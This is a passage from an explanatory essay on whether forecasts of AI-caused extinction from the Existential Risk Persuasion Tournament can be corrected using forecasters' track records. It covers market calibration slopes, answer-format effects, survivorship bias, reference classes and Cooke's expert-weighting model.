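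But a high figure can be the right answer for a forecaster who is unsure. Suppose they think the true chance is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million. The log score rewards reporting the average, about 0.5%, and if their uncertainty is justified, events like this will happen about 0.5% of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that scoring rules reward reporting the mean, but suggest that the median may be closer to what people consider their true belief. When beliefs range over several orders of magnitude, though, the median can be much lower than the mean, and reporting it would then understate how often such events happen.

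The incentive also can't explain the XPT's estimates directly, because the tournament did not reward accuracy on its extinction questions.

### How well forecasters have done on unlikely events

Most of the available evidence concerns probabilities well above those for AI extinction. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) examined Metaculus forecasts about 775 events with a fixed date, such as an election, and 798 that could happen at any time before a deadline. When forecasters gave a fixed-date event a 25% chance, it happened 23.2% of the time. When they gave the same chance to an event that could happen at any time before a deadline, it happened 17.1% of the time, so the stated odds were about 1.6 times too high.

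The study attributes this to forecasters wanting to be rewarded sooner. On this second kind of question, a "yes" can come early but a "no" has to wait for the deadline, which gives impatient forecasters a reason to favour "yes". AI extinction by 2100 could also happen at any time, and reducing the AI experts' odds by the same factor would turn 3% into 1.9%. However, the XPT's participants could not expect an early reward for accuracy on that question, and an error measured for forecasts of 25% may not apply to forecasts of 3%.

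Prediction markets may also overprice unlikely events. Researchers have long found that bettors pay too much for longshots, a pattern called the favourite–longshot bias. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) found signs of it in 178 resolved contracts on the prediction market Polymarket, where low-priced events happened less often than their prices implied. The study sorted the contracts into ten groups of between 2 and 50, and most of the largest deviations were in the smallest groups. It concluded that the sample could not establish the size of the bias.

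An analyst can also create an apparent bias in the opposite direction by checking the forecasts too soon. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) simulated a perfect forecaster and measured the calibration at several dates. The forecasts looked too low until every deadline had passed, because a question could resolve "yes" as soon as the event happened but could resolve "no" only at its deadline. In an extreme case, suppose 1,000 events each have a 1% chance of happening over 20 years. After ten years, about five questions will have resolved "yes" and none will have resolved "no". An analyst can avoid this bias by including only questions whose deadlines have passed, whether or not they resolved early.

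The XPT provides only weak evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule of predicting no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Predicting no change scores well on such questions whether the true probability is 1% or 0.01%.

AI achieved a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an event to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance. By itself, this is weak evidence that superforecasters' small probabilities are generally too low. If they had correctly given 2.3% to each of 38 independent events, there would have been a 59% chance of at least one happening.

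### Percentages and "1 in X"

The format of the question can change the answer by far more than any of these biases. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates alongside the XPT, and their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI by then. In a follow-up survey, it asked people from the same sample to answer in the form "1 in X" and gave them examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

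| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| AI extinction | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The second survey changed both the answer format and the examples. People may have chosen huge values of X because they had just read about chances of 1 in 300,000 and 1 in 10 million. Those who answered in percentages may have been drawn just as strongly towards whole numbers between 1 and 99. Testing percentages with the same examples, and "1 in X" with more ordinary examples, would help separate the effect of the format from that of the examples.

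*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that a 5% chance generally seems smaller to people than "1 in 20". Someone who wants to express "very unlikely" might therefore choose a lower probability when answering in the "1 in X" format. This could explain the direction of the change, but the effect seems far too weak to explain a factor of 600,000.

Wording also affects experts' answers. The survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked some AI researchers for the year by which an event would have a given probability, and others for its probability by a given year. These questions should produce consistent answers, but the wording affected the results for every event, so the paper averaged the two sets of answers.

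Even if the answer format affected experts much less than it affected the public, it would matter for the XPT. If asking for "1 in X" odds instead of percentages lowered the AI experts' answers by a factor of 100, their 3% would become 0.03%. A recalibration map fitted to percentages could not correct for this, because nobody knows which format gives more accurate answers. To find out, researchers would have to ask about many unlikely events in both formats and wait for the outcomes.

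### Why survivors only ever observe survival

Waiting to see what happens would not show whether estimates of extinction risk were accurate, because only survivors can score them. Suppose 100 worlds each have a 10% chance of extinction by 2100. In about 90 of them, people survive to score the forecasts. They all see that extinction did not happen, so a forecaster who said 0% gets a better score than one who correctly said 10%.

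*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* found that between 3% and 6% of the XPT's forecasts for each of four extinction questions were exactly zero, and that superforecasters gave 25 of the 31 zeros. The log score gives an infinite penalty for a wrong zero, but this doesn't deter forecasters from answering zero on extinction questions, because nobody would be alive to score them if they were wrong.

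An analyst should leave extinction questions out of a track record because of an observation selection effect, in which the outcome determines whether anyone is there to observe it. The XPT's questions about extinction by 2030 will resolve "no" if anyone is there to resolve them, so counting them as successes for low forecasts would make every higher forecast look too pessimistic, even if it was correct. For the same reason, the rule of three can't turn a long period without human extinction into a reliable upper limit on the risk.

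People disagree about whether survival is any evidence of a low risk. Some argue that it is not, because survivors could not have observed anything else. Others argue that it is, because people alive today are more likely to survive if the risk is low. The dispute makes almost no difference for the XPT's medians. The experts' median implies a 97% chance of survival to 2100 and the superforecasters' implies 99.6%, so survival would favour the superforecasters very slightly at most. The dispute would matter much more for an estimate that put the risk at 99%.

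Researchers can still check forecasts of lesser disasters despite the effect. *Extinction of the human species* notes that only some global catastrophes would cause extinction. If enough people and records remained, survivors could score a forecast that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity.

Their results would still be slightly biased. Suppose the AI experts' median forecasts for 2100 are exactly right, at 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction. Of 100 worlds, 12 have a catastrophe, and three of those end in extinction. Survivors live in the other 97 worlds, nine of which have had a catastrophe, a rate of 9.3%. The experts' correct 12% forecast would therefore look somewhat too high to the survivors.

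## Whether a correction carries over to other subjects and longer horizons

Even a very large track record would cover subjects other than AI catastrophe. A correction fitted to it would improve the XPT's estimates only if forecasters make the same errors on both kinds of question. This problem mostly doesn't arise for daily weather forecasts, and even long-range climate projections involve some of the same physical processes as the seasonal forecasts used to correct them.

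### The transfer assumption

Call the resolved questions the training class and the questions that need correcting the target class. For each stated probability p, a recalibration map gives the frequency with which events happened in the training class. The map is right for the target class if, for every p that forecasters state there,

P(event | p, target class) = P(event | p, training class)

The vertical bar means "given". If events forecasters put at 3% happened 1% of the time in the training class, events they put at 3% must also happen 1% of the time in the target class.

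The correction can still carry over if the two classes differ in other ways. Forecasters can give smaller probabilities in the target class, provided the training class contains enough small probabilities to fit the map in that range. They can also know much less about the target questions, as long as they recognise this and keep their answers closer to the base rate.

The assumption fails if events are rarer in the target class and forecasters don't allow for it. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the error:

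odds of the event given p = base-rate odds × P(p | event) / P(p | no event)

Suppose 40% of events happen in the training class and 5% in the target class. If forecasters respond to evidence in the same way in both, the likelihood ratio for a given forecast stays the same, but the base-rate odds fall from 0.67 to 0.053. If events forecast at 30% happened 30% of the time in the training class, a 30% forecast in the target class should then be corrected to 3.3%.

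The left-hand side of the first equation is hard to interpret for AI extinction. AI extinction will happen once or never, so its own frequency can only be 0% or 100%. The equation requires a larger class of events that includes AI extinction, and critics deny that there is one.

### Whether AI catastrophe belongs to a class of events

A reference class is the set of past cases used to make an estimate. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor place events on a spectrum according to how good their reference classes are. Past coin tosses are a very reliable guide to the next one. An estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which drivers the insurer counts as similar, but that is good enough to set a premium.

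Political events are harder to assign to a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Tetlock's example of a possible Greek exit from the euro, which looked unprecedented in 2015. An analyst could treat it as a failed negotiation, a country withdrawing from an international agreement or a forced change of currency, and each class has its own base rate. Tetlock considers such classes useful even for surprises like the collapse of the Soviet Union.

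Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for politics but argue that AI extinction is much less like past events. People have compared it with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these cases shows whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or whether people would lose control of it, which are the two questions forecasters mainly disagree about.

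The same objection applies to a forecaster's track record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone who has predicted many elections accurately and then predicts, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The person's record on elections would be no reason to believe the prediction about aliens.

Records of small events can sometimes be used to estimate how often catastrophic ones happen. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, so they can estimate the frequency of impacts larger than any on record. This depends on a known physical relationship, and nobody has found a similar one between minor AI accidents and extinction.

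Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* argues that good calibration on events with short horizons and similar precedents is no evidence about an estimate for something unprecedented. Superforecasters become calibrated on such short-horizon events, where they can learn from their mistakes.

The essay also reports the philosopher Alan Hájek's argument that the choice of reference class is a problem for every interpretation of probability, including those that treat probability as a personal degree of belief rather than a frequency. Anyone estimating the chance of a one-off event has to decide what kind of event it is. Extinction caused by AI could be classed as a new technology going wrong, a catastrophe for a species or a change in the nature of intelligence, and each description leads to a different estimate.

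Recalibration requires this choice twice, once when the expert arrives at 3% and again when the analyst selects the questions that determine the correction.

Both sets of critics accept some forecasts of new events. Narayanan and Kapoor call the lack of a reference class "a matter of degree, not kind". They don't object to academic forecasts of AI risk and think companies may find them helpful, but they don't want governments to base policy on them. The Cosmos Institute accepts subjective probabilities that later events can test. It gives the example of researchers who bet early on scaling laws, the regular improvement of AI systems with more data and computing power.

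If questions about AI catastrophe differ from ordinary forecasting questions only in degree, the lack of an identical precedent doesn't settle whether a correction carries over, since no past election is identical to the next one either. The answer depends on how much a correction changes with the subject and horizon, which researchers can measure for ordinary questions.

### The case for giving a number anyway

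Defenders of these estimates reply that people who refuse to give a number are still making a forecast. Someone who calls the risk "negligible" has made one, but readers will interpret the word differently. Governments also have to weigh other dangers with almost no precedents. Nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, but officials must still judge whether a particular decision makes their use more likely.

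The writer Scott Alexander argues more generally, in his 2024 essay *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, that a shortage of evidence is no reason to withhold a probability. The right probability of heads is 50% for a coin known to be fair, and also for a coin known to be biased when nobody knows which side the bias favours. The number is the same in both cases because a probability expresses how likely something is and doesn't have to express how much the forecaster knows.

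This is a good defence of stating 3%, but it makes recalibration harder to justify. A recalibration map applies the same correction to a 3% based on thousands of similar cases and a 3% based on argument alone, even though the second is likely to contain different errors.

Defenders also point out that good forecasters do well on wars, referendums and other events that don't belong to one obvious class. They think people who repeatedly misjudge near-term AI developments deserve less trust about the long term. Some concede that the exact probability of extinction matters less to governments than the warning signs forecasters identify while estimating it. They also accept that much of the disagreement about AI risk comes from different worldviews, which a correction for overconfidence would not remove.

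### Hard questions and easy questions

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that the same people can be overconfident on one set of questions and underconfident on another. In a typical experiment, people choose between two answers and say how sure they are. They tend to be too confident on hard questions and not confident enough on easy ones, a pattern called the hard–easy effect.

Suppose people say they are 75% sure of their answers on two sets of questions, but get 60% right on the hard set and 90% right on the easy set. The table shows the straight-line map, with no intercept, that would correct their confidence on each set.

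| Set of questions | Stated confidence | Correct answers | Slope | 3% would become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 75% | 60% | 0.37 | 22% |
| Easy | 75% | 90% | 2.0 | 0.1% |

The people are the same in both rows, but the corrected estimates differ by a factor of more than 200. The correct slope depends on both the forecasters and the questions, so no single correction for a person or group applies to every set of questions.

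Part of the effect may come from how researchers define difficulty. If they call a question hard because few people answered it correctly, the hard set will contain many questions on which people were unlucky. Accuracy on that set will be lower than confidence, even if people were calibrated across all the questions. Researchers can avoid this by classifying the questions before they see anyone's answers.

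To apply a map to AI extinction, an analyst would have to decide which set of questions AI extinction resembles. Forecasting the next eight decades of a new technology seems hard, which suggests a slope below 1, and that would raise both groups' estimates. But the evidence for the hard–easy effect comes from people's confidence in individual answers, and the XPT's group medians may need a different correction.

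### How the slope varies in prediction markets

Prediction markets provide a much larger test. A contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so people usually read a price of 70 cents as a probability of 70%. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) used 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket to measure how the correction depends on subject, horizon and trade size.

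Le sorted the Kalshi trades into six subjects, nine horizons and four sizes, and fitted a straight-line map with a slope and an intercept to each of the 216 combinations. The average slope rose from 0.99 in the last hour before a contract closed to 1.32 more than a month before. Prices were therefore about right just before closing but too close to 50% much earlier, as in the favourite–longshot bias.

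The average conceals large differences between subjects. The table gives Le's slopes at four of the nine horizons, with all trade sizes combined.

| Subject | Last hour | One to two days | One week to one month | More than one month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Cryptocurrency prices | 0.99 | 1.21 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.82 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
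| Weather | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

In politics, prices were too cautious at almost every horizon. A slope of 1.83 would turn a price of 70 cents into a probability of 83%. Weather prices were too extreme in the last two days, perhaps because traders overreacted to new forecasts. Sports prices were close to calibrated in the last week or so before the event, but earlier than that they were as cautious as political prices.

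A correction fitted to sports contracts a day or two before they closed would have barely changed political prices at the same horizon, although those prices needed a slope of 1.52. It would also have missed most of the adjustment that sports contracts needed more than a month before closing. A correction can therefore fail when applied to a different subject at the same horizon, or to the same subject at a longer one.

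Even "politics" is too broad a class for a single correction. Le found slopes between 1.53 and 2.87 for contracts on the US Electoral College, depending on the horizon, but between 0.54 and 1.64 for contracts on the actions of the Trump administration. Large trades in Kalshi's political markets had a slope of 1.74, compared with 1.19 for trades of a single contract. The difference by trade size was not robust on Polymarket, although political prices there were also too close to 50%, with an average slope of 1.45.

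### Testing transfer directly

Le used subject, horizon and trade size to predict the slopes. When Le left out one of the 216 combinations at a time, the model explained 71.5% of the variation in the omitted slopes. Predictions were poor when Le left out a whole subject and estimated its slopes from the other five. This second test is much closer to what an analyst would do with the XPT, whose record contains no catastrophes. It is easier than the XPT case in one respect, since all six subjects shared the same market and range of horizons.

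The differences between subjects are less certain than the number of trades suggests, because thousands of trades can depend on one election result. Allowing for this made the standard errors about 50 times as large. Le estimates that roughly half of the variation among the 216 slopes is noise. After adjustment for this noise, the slope for politics was on average only about 0.11 above the mean for all subjects, and the slope for weather about 0.07 below it. This gives some support to carrying a correction over to other subjects, since they may be more alike than the raw slopes suggest.

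Small differences in a correction's slope matter far more for small probabilities. A slope of 1.2 on the log-odds scale changes 40% to 38%, but it lowers 3% to 1.5%. A correction could transfer well enough for everyday forecasts and still be wrong by a factor of two for AI extinction.

### Applying the market slopes to the XPT

Applying the average slope of 1.32 for horizons beyond a month, with no intercept, lowers the experts' 3% to about 1.0%. The table shows the results of using the slope for a single subject instead.

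| Record used, more than one month ahead | Slope | AI experts' 3% becomes | Superforecasters' 0.38% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 0.96 | 3.4% | 0.47% |
| Finance | 1.20 | 1.5% | 0.13% |
| Average over subjects and trade sizes | 1.32 | 1.0% | 0.064% |
| Cryptocurrency prices | 1.36 | 0.88% | 0.051% |
| Weather | 1.37 | 0.85% | 0.049% |
| Politics | 1.73 | 0.24% | 0.0065% |
| Sports | 1.74 | 0.24% | 0.0062% |

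The experts' corrected estimate varies by a factor of about 15, and nothing about AI extinction shows whether forecasts of it should be corrected like forecasts of the Oscars or like forecasts of elections. Hájek's reference class problem therefore measurably affects the correction.

Even this range is doubtful. Le used only prices between 5 and 95 cents, so applying the slopes to 3% extrapolates below the data, and applying them to 0.38% extrapolates much further. The calculation also ignores the intercepts, which Le says analysts must keep when they are not close to zero. Without an intercept, the correction leaves a probability of 50% unchanged. If it instead left 1% unchanged, a slope of 1.32 would raise the experts' estimate from 3% to 4.2%.

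The gap in horizon is larger. Le's Kalshi data run from July 2021 to the end of 2025, so no resolved contract could have lasted more than four and a half years. The XPT's forecasts for 2100 had 78 years to run. A month is about 730 times as long as an hour, and 78 years is about 940 times as long as a month. If the slope rose as much between a month and 78 years as it did between an hour and a month, it would reach about 1.65, and a 3% forecast would become about 0.3%. The market data don't show whether the slope would keep rising, level off or fall.

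### Why market prices may need a different correction

Transaction costs and limits on profitable trading may explain some of the caution in long-range market prices. Le lists both as possible explanations, alongside misjudged probabilities and differences of opinion, but says the data are not enough to identify which is responsible.

The cost of tying up money shows how this could work. Suppose everyone knows that an event has a 3% chance of happening within a year, and traders want a 5% return on their money. A contract that pays $1 if the event does not happen will pay 97 cents on average, so traders will pay at most 92.4 cents for it today. The contract that pays $1 if the event does happen can therefore trade at up to 7.6 cents without making it worthwhile for anyone to bet against the event.

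Someone who read that price as a probability would think the market had overestimated the risk. The slope needed to turn 7.6% into 3% is 1.39, slightly more than Le's average for long horizons, even though nobody in the example has a mistaken belief. The XPT's participants did not have to tie up money for decades to say that extinction was unlikely, so a slope that came from this cost should not transfer to their estimates.

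Le's main pattern is also the opposite of what the hard–easy effect would suggest. Events further in the future are generally harder to predict, so the effect implies overconfidence and slopes below 1 at long horizons. But the markets had slopes above 1 in every subject except entertainment. The difference could arise because a price combines many people's information, and averaged forecasts are usually cautious. An analyst can't tell from this evidence which pattern to expect from a panel of experts forecasting 2100.

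### One million forecasts in twelve subjects

A second large study had more encouraging results on calibration. Justin Dickerson, Michael Gilead and colleagues at Tel Aviv University examined 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, covering ten years, twelve subjects and horizons from hours to years (PNAS, October 2026). Overall, events happened about as often as the forecasts implied. Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, considers the range of subjects a particular strength of the study.

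The forecasts were already calibrated a quarter of the way through a contract's life, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026). They became more accurate later mainly because discrimination improved. Forecasters with little information apparently kept their probabilities suitably moderate, as they would have to on questions about AI catastrophe. However, a two-week contract has only about ten days left when it is a quarter of the way through.

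The study also found consistent errors in some subjects. NEWSru.co.il reports that the platforms overestimated the chances of events in military conflicts, international relations and technology, and underestimated those of election-related events. The published abstract calls these areas "highly consequential". An earlier version, *The knowability of the future*, states that calibration persists across subjects despite the biases, while the published abstract claims this only for "many domains".

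Errors in opposite directions can cancel out when a researcher combines subjects. Suppose forecasters give a 30% chance to each of 500 conflict events, of which 100 happen, and to each of 500 election events, of which 200 happen. Overall, 300 of the 1,000 events happen, so the forecasts look perfectly calibrated and a correction fitted to the combined record leaves 30% unchanged. The correct value is 20% for the conflict events and 40% for the election events.

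Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, objects to judging markets by calibration, because calibration does not measure how well forecasts distinguish events that happen from events that don't. Decker instead compared the markets' Brier scores with those of other forecasts and found that the markets consistently did better, except against sports betting odds. The markets therefore do more than repeat base rates, but their advantage on ordinary questions is not evidence about unprecedented ones.

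The PNAS study and Le's contradict each other less than they seem to. Le's slopes above 1 imply that events priced below 50% happen less often than their prices suggest, which would look like overestimation in a subject where most events are unlikely. The two studies also group and weight the data differently. Both find that the right correction depends on the subject, and the PNAS study also finds that forecasts across a broad mixture of subjects need almost no correction.

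If experienced forecasters are roughly calibrated across twelve subjects, they may also be roughly calibrated on a thirteenth. That would be a reason to leave the XPT estimates alone rather than recalibrate them. This argument applies more naturally to the superforecasters than to the AI experts, whom the XPT's organisers did not select for past accuracy.

### Forecasts checked up to 25 years later

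Very few studies have tested probability forecasts over decades. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock and colleagues (2023) tested forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to countries' borders over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. They chose slow-changing subjects to give long-range forecasters a reasonable chance of being accurate.

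Specialists were more accurate than experts from other fields on questions about nuclear proliferation, but had no such advantage on questions about borders. Both subjects are political and slow-moving, so forecasting skill may not carry over even between subjects that look alike.

Another result is more favourable to transfer. On topics where specialists had no short-run advantage, accuracy declined faster as the horizon lengthened, so a short-range record may help to identify the subjects on which long-range forecasts deserve some trust. But this result concerns how accurate experts are compared with other people, and it doesn't give the slope or intercept needed to correct their probabilities.

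Nuclear proliferation is also an easier test than AI extinction. Several countries had already built nuclear weapons by 1988, so experts could study how and why governments built them. Few others have done so since, so the outcomes provide only limited evidence about calibration. Even the 25-year forecasts cover less than a third of the XPT's longest horizon.

### How the choice of record changes the direction

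A correction based on Le's long-range markets would lower the experts' estimate of AI extinction from 3% to about 1.0%. The PNAS study's finding on technology also supports lowering it, because the platforms expected too many technological events to happen. But forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. An intercept fitted to questions about AI progress would raise the estimate if the analyst treated extinction as one more AI development that forecasters might underestimate.

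AI extinction belongs to both the class of AI questions and the wider class of technology questions, so the analyst can't choose between them on membership alone. The AI class looks more relevant, but it has fewer questions, and a single surprise affects many of them. Many of the questions in the technology class have nothing to do with AI.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the record on AI progress justified doubling the experts' odds. Their 3% estimate would rise to 5.8%, whereas a correction based on Le's long-range markets would lower it to 1.0%. An analyst who thought the two records equally likely to be the right guide would average the results and get 3.4%, close to the original 3%.

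## Choosing between experts by their past accuracy

An analyst who can't decide which correction to apply could leave everyone's estimates unchanged and give more weight to the forecasters who have been most accurate. This requires a weaker assumption than recalibration, which helps only if forecasters err in the same direction and by the same amount on AI catastrophe as they did on the resolved questions. Weighting helps as long as the forecasters who did better on the resolved questions also do better on AI catastrophe, even if everyone's errors are different there.

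Weighting is also limited because a weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest estimates. Any weighting of the two groups' medians in the XPT for AI-caused extinction by 2100 therefore gives a figure between 0.38% and 3%. If both medians are too high or both are too low, no choice of weights will produce the right figure.

### Cooke's classical model

The best-known method of this kind is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke and colleagues developed in the 1980s. According to Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), officials relied on it during the long volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, and analysts have used it for aviation safety and public health.

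The analyst first writes seed questions, often about ten, from the experts' own field. The experts don't know the answers, but the analyst knows them or soon will. For each question, each expert gives a median and a range, usually the 5th and 95th percentiles. These three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain the true answer 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

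The first score measures how well the expert's answers match those percentages. Write pᵢ for the expected share of true answers in each interval, sᵢ for the observed share, and N for the number of seed questions. The analyst calculates

D = 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

and then the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by luck. (For large N, D follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.) That probability is the expert's score. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, call it "statistical accuracy" because the word "calibration" led engineers to think that the method adjusts the experts' answers. It only changes how much each expert counts.

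The second score, information, rewards narrow ranges. The analyst takes a span wide enough to include every expert's percentiles and the true answer, plus a margin of 10%, and works out the share rᵢ of that span in each of the expert's four intervals. Then

information = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ)

Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of their two scores. The table shows three invented experts who answered the same ten questions. To keep the arithmetic simple, every question's span is 0 to 100, and each expert gave the same percentiles for every question.

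| Percentiles given (5th, 50th, 95th) | True answers in the four intervals | Statistical accuracy | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 40, 80 | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 16% |
| 20, 40, 60 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 83% |
| 35, 40, 45 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 0.6% |

The third expert is by far the most informative but gets almost no weight, because six of the ten correct answers fell outside the expert's ranges, which should have contained nine.

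Finally, the analyst chooses a cutoff and gives zero weight to experts whose statistical accuracy falls below it. Analysts usually choose the cutoff that gives the weighted panel the best combined score on the seed questions. This can eliminate nearly every expert, and in 12 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined, the weighted panel was identical to its best single expert.

Ten questions are far too few to fit a recalibration slope, but they are often enough to identify an expert like the third one. Such experts are common. Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts in the same 33 studies were statistically accurate. The best expert's statistical accuracy was on average about 890,000 times the worst expert's.

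### Performance weights on new questions

Performance weights beat equal weights on the seed questions in 32 of the 33 studies. But those questions had also determined the weights, and the questions the experts were hired to answer seldom resolve, so they could rarely serve as a separate test. Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights using 80% of each study's seed questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights won in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about one time in a thousand if the two methods were equally good. Their average advantage in the combined score fell from a factor of 3.4 to 1.4.

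The remaining advantage came entirely from narrower ranges. On the held-out questions, the weighted panels were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their statistical accuracy was only about 75% as high. Someone planning an evacuation may accept slightly worse calibration for a range half as wide. The benefit is less clear for a single probability like 3%, which has no range to narrow.

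The results also varied greatly between panels. In a study labelled "San Diego", with eight experts and ten seed questions, performance weights did much better than equal weights on the seed questions. But when the researchers set the weights using only some of those questions, performance weights did worse than equal weights on the rest, no matter how many questions they used. Neither the number of experts nor the number of seed questions predicted where the method would work. The best predictor was the statistical accuracy of the panel's best expert, with a correlation of 0.50, which suggests that performance weighting needs at least one clearly good expert.

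Earlier tests had been less favourable. Robert Clemen left out one seed question at a time in 14 studies and found that performance weights did better in nine, which could easily be luck. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies but none when they extended the analysis to 40.

Cooke replied that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights, and gave an example with a coin. One expert says the coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%. After five heads and five tails, they have done equally well, so the weighted forecast is 50%. If the analyst leaves out one of the tails, the record has five heads and four tails, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the forecast for tails drops to 32%. The missing toss was a tail, so the forecast looks bad, and the same thing happens whichever toss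 is left out.

The bias is real, but the weights are also unstable. In the example, one toss gave one of two equally good experts four times the weight of the other. In real studies, removing a single seed question can change an expert's statistical accuracy by a factor of three or more. The most favourable evidence also comes from the method's inventor, although Colson and Cooke used another research team's code and corrected the errors they found in it. Their test can't show whether experts who do well on seed questions also do well on the questions that matter, because almost none of those have resolved.

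### The first accuracy results from the XPT

The XPT allows the same test on people who have also estimated the risk of extinction. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which scores the participants on the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by the middle of that year. The questions cover AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons.

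Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

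Individual participants did not beat either the no-change rule or a rule that extended the current trend. The trend rule did well partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly.

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times as much as choosing the best group over the worst would have. There is weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat trend extrapolation.

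The groups were similarly accurate overall but differed widely on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities that each group assigned to what AI systems actually achieved.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
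| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. An analyst could start with equal weights for the two groups, which give an average probability of 1.7% for human extinction from AI by 2100, and then multiply each group's weight by the probabilities it gave to the four outcomes. If the outcomes were independent, the experts would end up with about 65 times the superforecasters' weight, and the average would be 3.0%. If one surprise about the pace of progress explains all four outcomes, the experts should get only two to four times the weight, and the average would be between 2.2% and 2.5%.

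On the climate questions, by contrast, the superforecasters were more accurate than the experts. Renewable hydrogen cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

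Experts in each field may have expected their technology to advance faster than the superforecasters did, which would explain why the experts were more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. If so, their better results on AI would be little evidence of how well they understand its dangers.

### Why accuracy did not favour either side

The Forecasting Research Institute also divided participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute concluded that short-run accuracy has so far provided little evidence about whose long-run estimates to believe.

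A correlation near zero could mean that forecasting skill is unrelated to views on extinction, or that 38 questions measure skill too poorly to reveal a real connection. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) used simulated tournaments to show that even 100 questions are too few to reliably separate skilled forecasters from lucky ones. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) likewise suggest that dependable scores may take 100 or more resolved questions. Superforecasters did show lasting skill by staying highly accurate for two years running, but it took hundreds of questions to establish this.

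Statisticians call the effect of poor measurement on a correlation attenuation. A forecaster's score is part skill and part luck. The luck spreads the scores out but has no connection with anyone's view of extinction, so it weakens the correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁R₂)

R₁ is the reliability of the accuracy scores, the share of their variance that comes from lasting differences in skill. R₂ is the reliability of the stated beliefs. It is also below 1, because people would give somewhat different numbers on another day.

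Reliability rises with the number of questions n. If c is the correlation between people's relative scores on any two questions, then

R₁ = nc / (1 + (n − 1)c)

The table assumes that c is 0.01, R₂ is 0.8 and the true correlation between skill and beliefs is 0.4. The last column instead shows how large the true correlation could be if the observed correlation among 169 people were exactly zero. It relies on the fact that luck alone would produce observed correlations between about −0.15 and 0.15 in 95% of samples of this size.

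| Questions answered | Reliability of accuracy scores | Correlation one would expect to observe | True correlations compatible with an observed zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.13 | 0.13 | −0.47 to 0.47 |
| 38 | 0.28 | 0.19 | −0.32 to 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.24 to 0.24 |
| 500 | 0.83 | 0.33 | −0.18 to 0.18 |

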